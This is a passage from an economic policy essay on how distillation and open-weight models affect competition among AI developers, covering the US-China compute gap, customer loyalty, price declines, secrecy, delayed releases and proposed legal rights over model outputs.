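National estimates, which are better evidence than a comparison of two buildings, show a similar gap. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. A Chinese laboratory can therefore collect as many answers from Claude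 as it likes and still lack the chips to train a model of the same size or serve as many customers.

Money raised early makes the advantage larger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued that whichever of the two companies went public first would have an advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff. By the time Anthropic filed for its offering, it had agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the whole of Horinger at 0.286 gigawatts.

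### How loyal the customers are

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to more than 1,000 in early April. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, estimated that the company had 54% of the corporate market for AI coding and that its existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier.

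PitchBook argues that a lead on test scores lasts only six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. If so, customers still provide income after copies arrive, which is A in the break-even condition. But spending can grow this fast simply because the models are useful, so the growth doesn't show that customers would stay if a rival offered the same quality for less.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's models had, in Mowshowitz's view, fallen behind its rivals' in practical quality, and the company's growth slowed. Revenue still rose 45% in three months, so customers did not leave in large numbers, though some may have given new work to other suppliers.

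Newer research is less certain about monopoly than the 2023 paper. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale that may later concentrate the market. At least 14 companies had models at or near the frontier in October 2024, according to a post on the research by the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* reports that one newcomer reached the top in 17 months.

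*AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, also raises the concern that developers will have growing reasons to combine with their suppliers and with companies that sell AI to consumers. A company that owned the chips, the model and the office software that most people use could shut out a rival with an equally good model, because copying the model would not help the rival reach customers.

### How fast ability spreads

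The Hoover Institution estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, writes in *AI* that the lead was three to six months and grew to nine during 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open-weight models are probably at least this far behind the best American closed ones.

This lag is hard to measure because it depends on the task. A Chinese model might reach an American model's score on a programming test after four months but take a year to match it on long, unfamiliar projects. Well-known tests are also the easiest to train for.

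Even a short lead can be very valuable. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, six to nine months of revenue is $34 billion to $50 billion, before the cost of serving customers. The company would not lose all of its revenue as soon as an equally good model appeared, and Chinese laboratories lag partly because they lack chips, not only because copying takes time. But the figure helps explain why investors still fund new models that rivals will match within a year.

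Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen steeply. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged software developers $30 per million input tokens. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents, 200 times less, for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that came close to GPT-4 on many tests. Korinek and Vipra found that AI developers were setting prices close to the cost of running their models, as economists expect when several firms sell nearly the same thing.

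Copying is only one possible cause of this fall in price. Chips became faster, engineers found ways to get the same results from smaller models, and some companies may have charged less than their costs to win customers. Part of the drop came from OpenAI replacing its own product with GPT-4o mini. The best evidence would be prices just before and after a rival released a distilled model of similar quality.

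Many American companies now use cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among these companies, and finds that businesses choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs see this as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

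Their report is good evidence that capable models have spread beyond the companies with the most computing power. It is weaker evidence of unauthorized copying, because a business that downloads an open-weight model usually has the developer's permission. Distillation may have helped make those models good, but how much it helped is still disputed.

### Many sellers, few trainers

Concentration and spread can happen together because the AI industry has several layers. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

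| Layer | What a newcomer needs | Number of competitors | Main effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Chip designs and access to specialized factories | Very few | More developers who want chips |
| Large data centers | Capital, electricity and building permits | Few | More models to run |
| Frontier models | Huge computing power and scarce researchers | Few | Shorter lead over rivals |
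| Models some months behind | Moderate computing power and open weights or a teacher model | Many | Much cheaper entry |
| Products built on models | A useful idea and customers | Very many | Cheaper models, but also faster imitation |

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind them, partly because few engineers had the skills to build a frontier model, while many more could build one that was slightly behind. Distillation and open weights have since made it even easier to build a model slightly behind the frontier.

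Copying in one layer of the AI industry can increase profit in another. If twenty companies sell equally good models, none of them can charge much more than its costs, but all twenty need chips and data centers. Vipra and Korinek noted a similar effect with AI-generated training data, which can reduce a developer's need for other data but takes computing power to generate. A market with many chatbot brands may look competitive to users while most of the profit goes to a few suppliers.

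The suppliers' position isn't permanent either. Chip makers face competition, and the fall in share prices in November shows how quickly investors can change their minds about them. UBS, a bank, estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data center capacity it expected the United States to add in 2028. A shortage would raise the value of existing data centers and make it harder for new developers to enter.

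Developments in late 2026 may reveal more about which layer matters most. Parekh describes American moves against the smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and outputs of American models that Chinese laboratories had relied on. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether losing the chips or losing the outputs caused it, because both happened at about the same time.

### Secrecy and delayed release

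A developer that has no legal means to stop copying can disclose less about its work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI was the first to build a commercial success on it. After ChatGPT appeared, Google, which had long published its AI research freely, began to hold papers back until the work was in a product. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, and Google did the same with PaLM 2.

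Secrecy among frontier AI developers fits the history of patents, since Swiss watchmakers and Dutch margarine makers also hid methods that the law did not protect. Secrecy slows other researchers as well as copiers. Vipra and Korinek warn that as it grows, challengers will find it harder to catch up by adopting the leaders' technology, which could make the industry more concentrated.

Delaying a release is a more expensive form of secrecy. Nobody can distill a model they can't use, but the developer also earns nothing from selling it. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month for six months, until copies arrived. If the developer delays the release by four months, copies also arrive four months later, so it still earns $6 billion, but later. If a rival releases an equally good model during the delay, the developer earns much less.

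Delaying a model's release therefore makes commercial sense only if the developer can use the model for something more valuable in the meantime, such as building the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The better models become at AI research, the more a developer has to gain from keeping one to itself for a while.

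Developers also hold models back because they think release would be dangerous. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered, and a company worried about copying has a reason to talk about safety instead.

The motives should lead to different behavior, though. A developer that mainly fears copying would let its own staff use the model freely, and might sell finished products made with it while refusing direct access. It would release the model once a rival had an equally good one, because there would be little left to protect. A developer that mainly fears harm would probably also limit use by its own staff, invite outsiders to test the model, and keep withholding it even after a rival had released its own.

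Few cases will be this clear, because a dangerous model may also be valuable. The distinction still matters for the law. Stronger protection against copying could persuade a developer to release a model it was hiding from competitors, but it gives no reason to release one that might help someone make a biological weapon. The law would do harm if it encouraged developers to release dangerous models as well.

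### Who would gain from stronger protection

Ordinary copyright in outputs would do little for a developer because, under a rule like Britain's, the person who typed the prompt would usually own it. A law that let developers forbid others from training on their models' outputs would have a much larger effect. It might help some kinds of challenger but not others.

A small laboratory might spend $50 million on a model that is unusually good at chemistry. If a large developer can distill that model for $2 million and add the result to a service that millions of people already use, the laboratory may never recover its money. Teece described this danger. An exclusive right would help, because the laboratory could sue the large developer or charge it for a license to the outputs.

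A start-up with some open weights and modest computing power might plan to compete with the large developer by training on the best answers it can buy. The same law would let the large developer refuse to sell its answers for this purpose. The start-up would then have to pay human experts to write examples, or learn from weaker models, and its costs would rise while it was trying to match a company with far more customers.

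The second situation seems much more common at the frontier, because challengers most want to learn from the companies with the strongest models. Those companies can also afford to monitor for copying and fight long lawsuits, whereas a chemistry laboratory might never notice that a larger company had trained on its answers. A broad right would therefore probably protect incumbents more than challengers, even if the law gave both the same right.

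A narrower right, such as one that covers only large-scale copying or lasts for a limited time, could reduce the problem. But even two years, the shortest term suggested in the British consultation, is long when rivals catch up in six to nine months. By the time the right expired, its owner would probably have released several better models, and the older outputs would do little to help a challenger catch up.
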